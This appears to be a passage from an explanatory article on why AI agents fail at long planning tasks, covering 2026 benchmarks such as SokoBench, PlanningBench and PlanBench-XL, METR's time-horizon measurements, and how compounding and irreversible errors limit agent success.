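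These were early reasoning models, and the limit of roughly 100 correct moves no longer holds for the best current models. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps.

### Benchmarks from 2026

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, January 2026) removes nearly all the choices from Sokoban to isolate the effect of length. Each of its 80 maps is a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between, so the player only has to keep pushing in the same direction. The corridors are 5 to 100 squares long, and each length appears in four orientations.

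DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b, all released in 2025, attempted each map eight times. Their accuracy fell once the solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves, and in long corridors they failed almost completely. Monti and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have a fundamental limit on how far ahead they can plan.

The paper's own analysis suggests a simpler cause, which is that the models miscounted the squares. If each square carries a small chance of a miscount, the chance of a correct answer shrinks according to the compounding formula. In a second experiment, GPT-5-mini only had to describe the map in PDDL, and a classical planner then found the moves, but this helped only modestly. The description contained syntax errors in only 7 of 320 runs, but it often had the wrong dimensions, so the planner solved a different corridor. Because the failures persisted even with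 a perfect planner, they came mostly from misreading the map.

*PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) tests models on tasks closer to office work. Its 467 problems include hiring plans, work shifts, delivery routes and the allocation of materials. The prompt contains all the necessary information, and the model writes one plan without tools. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, then checks the plan against a list of requirements.

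| Model | Checklist items met (%) | Plans that met every item (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 92.35 | 63.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.36 | 53.25 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro, high reasoning setting | 84.02 | 44.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.04 | 33.07 |
| Qwen3-30B | 57.40 | 12.15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.11 | 0.27 |

The gap between the two columns is another case of compounding. If GPT-5.4 met each item 92.35% of the time, independently of the others, it would satisfy a six-item checklist 62% of the time and a 15-item checklist 30% of the time. But on problems with 15 or more items, it satisfied the whole list 40% of the time. Its errors therefore seem to cluster in some plans, leaving more plans error-free than if the errors were independent.

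Most failed plans contained a wrong calculation or assignment, such as a scheduling conflict. This was the main error in 65.5% of GPT-5.4's failures, compared with 15.1% for leaving out a requirement and 11.3% for losing track of the plan as it changed. The model usually interpreted the task correctly and handled most of it well, but one bad decision was enough to make the plan fail.

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, June 2026), which comes from a different group than PlanBench, requires the model to act and read the results, as a ReAct agent does. It contains 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools. Each tool turns one kind of information into another, such as an order number into a refund status. The agent can't see the full list of tools, so it has to search for them, either forwards from the information it has or backwards from the information it needs. The shortest solution to each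 task takes five to nine tool calls, and the agent has up to 100 turns.

| Model | Correct answers (%) | Average turns | Invalid tool calls (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.06 | 19.55 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.08 | 31.41 | 8.27 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.19 | 57.87 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.90 | 22.92 | 6.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.96 | 19.13 | 21.47 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 3.07 | 10.81 | 51.71 |

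The other four, all small Qwen and Llama models, scored below 3%. Stronger models searched backwards from the goal more often. The weaker ones mostly looked for tools they could use immediately, which gave them a next step but didn't show whether it led toward the goal.

Liu and colleagues classified the failed runs by where they broke down. In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures, the agent made some progress, then called a tool that didn't help and never made progress again. They call this "irrecoverable drift". That share partly reflects how they define the term, because almost any failed run that starts well will end with calls that don't help.

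Before 78% of the unhelpful calls, the agent's searches had already found a tool that would have advanced the task. The agents tended to use tools from their latest searches, but the useful tool had often appeared in an earlier one. So they usually failed to choose the right tool from those they had found, or to remember it.

The researchers also tested recovery by disabling tools while leaving at least one route to the answer. GPT-5.4's accuracy dropped from 51.90% to about 30% when a single route remained, and to 11.36% when that route was the longest. In another test, the researchers told agents to keep exploring whenever they were about to finish with a wrong answer, up to five times. Most models gained less than five points, so the agents needed more than extra time and a hint that something was wrong.

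### TravelPlanner since 2024

TravelPlanner, a benchmark from 2024, shows how quickly such a score can become outdated. An agent has to plan a trip that meets a budget and other requirements, and the plan fails if it violates any of them. GPT-3.5-Turbo succeeded only 0.7% of the time with the best of several prompting methods, including ReAct.

In experiments by Zhao and colleagues in May 2026, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters produced fully correct plans for 28.85% of TravelPlanner tasks, averaged over the benchmark's three parts. After reinforcement learning on 300 PlanningBench problems, none of them from TravelPlanner, it reached 46.86%. The comparison with 2024 is rough because the two groups may have scored the plans or supplied the travel information differently, but such differences are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

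Today's leading models would very likely score higher than these on TravelPlanner, because GPT-5.4 solved 63.17% of the problems on PlanningBench, while a Qwen model of this size solved 12.15%.

The kind of training problem mattered. An early batch of about 1,000 problems, many of which allowed several loosely acceptable answers, brought no clear improvement. Zhao and colleagues think the model could earn rewards for partly correct plans without learning to make the parts fit together. They then switched to problems with a well-defined best solution. Models trained on 300 of these did better than models trained on a similar number of human-written problems, which reached only 33.86% on TravelPlanner.

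### METR's time horizons

Agents look much more capable in tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of a task by the time a human expert needs for it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it would succeed half the time. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR runs the models inside agent programs, including ReAct, and fits a curve of the form

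P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the result is 50%. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. The experts whom METR timed were also new to each project, and someone familiar with it would be quicker.

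METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. GPT-5 later reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, but by March considered that much too low.

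The estimate for Opus 4.6 has a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the agent solved most of the tasks and few long ones remained. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, 31 took people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of those. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR has relied more on other evidence for newer models. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved, though it occasionally misread subtle instructions. In September, METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. In November, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable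 tasks", meaning tasks whose results a program can check.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They warned that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update added tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review.

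Task length is an imperfect measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and can be scored automatically. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models in the title, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

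In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projected time horizons with what OpenAI and Google report about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam derived the projections from general capability scores, so the comparison is evidence against extrapolating METR's trend to everyday research, but it doesn't show that METR's own measurements are wrong.

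METR's results are also evidence about compounding error. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures were random slips, with an even chance of failure in every run, all six runs would agree on only about 3% of the tasks, but they agreed on about two thirds. Most of the failures must therefore have come from something in the task that the agent could not handle, and further attempts would not have helped.

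### Repairable and irreversible mistakes

Agents can finish software tasks that take an expert a working day, yet fail at planning problems with nine tool calls. Some of the same models are tested on both kinds of task. METR added GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to its measurements in April 2026, and both models also appear in PlanningBench and PlanBench-XL.

A likely reason is that mistakes in software are easy to see and fix. When a program crashes, the error message often identifies the faulty line. The agent can edit that line, run the program again and keep everything that already works. Its files also preserve its progress, so it depends less on remembering what it has done. METR's original paper attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to agents being more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Luo and colleagues measured gains from testing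 and repair that fit this account.

In the Tower of Hanoi, SokoBench and PlanningBench tests, by contrast, the model gets no feedback before it submits its only answer. It can reread its draft, but rereading does not reliably catch errors in long, exact work. A staff schedule with one wrong assignment then gets the same score as a wholly useless one.

Other tasks give feedback only after a mistake can't be undone. A Sokoban player who pushes a box into a corner can see the mistake but can't get the box out. A greedy policy does worst in these situations. Suppose an agent has 100 routine steps, gets each right 99% of the time and repairs 90% of its mistakes. It completes all the steps successfully 90% of the time. If the task also includes two choices that it can't undo, and it gets each right 80% of the time, its overall success rate drops to 58%. Even if it repaired every routine mistake,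 its success rate would be only 64%.

PlanBench-XL tests fairly directly whether error messages matter. Liu and colleagues disabled the same tools each time and varied only what the replacements returned. Some returned an explicit error, and others returned a useless value without warning, such as "tuna" as the status of a refund. All the models tested this way did worst with the silent failures. The models also tried to use values from unreliable tools in later calls slightly more often with silent failures (12.0% of attempts) than with explicit errors (9.7%). A clear error message helps an agent notice that it has gone wrong, but the agent still has to find another way to complete the task.

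Training could also explain part of the contrast. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can score the result, as it can for much of coding and mathematics. Models have therefore practiced most on tasks that also give them the best feedback while they work, and none of these studies separates the effect of practice from that of feedback. Planning problems can also be checked automatically, and the large gain on TravelPlanner after only 300 training problems suggests that some of the remaining failures reflect a lack of practice.

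Both explanations predict that agents should do worst where nobody can check a result quickly, and METR's recent tests fit that prediction. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. On an open-ended research task in June, Mythos 5 chose poorly which measures of success to pursue. If an agent picks the wrong measure at the start, every later step may succeed by that measure, and the agent will get no error message prompting it to go back.
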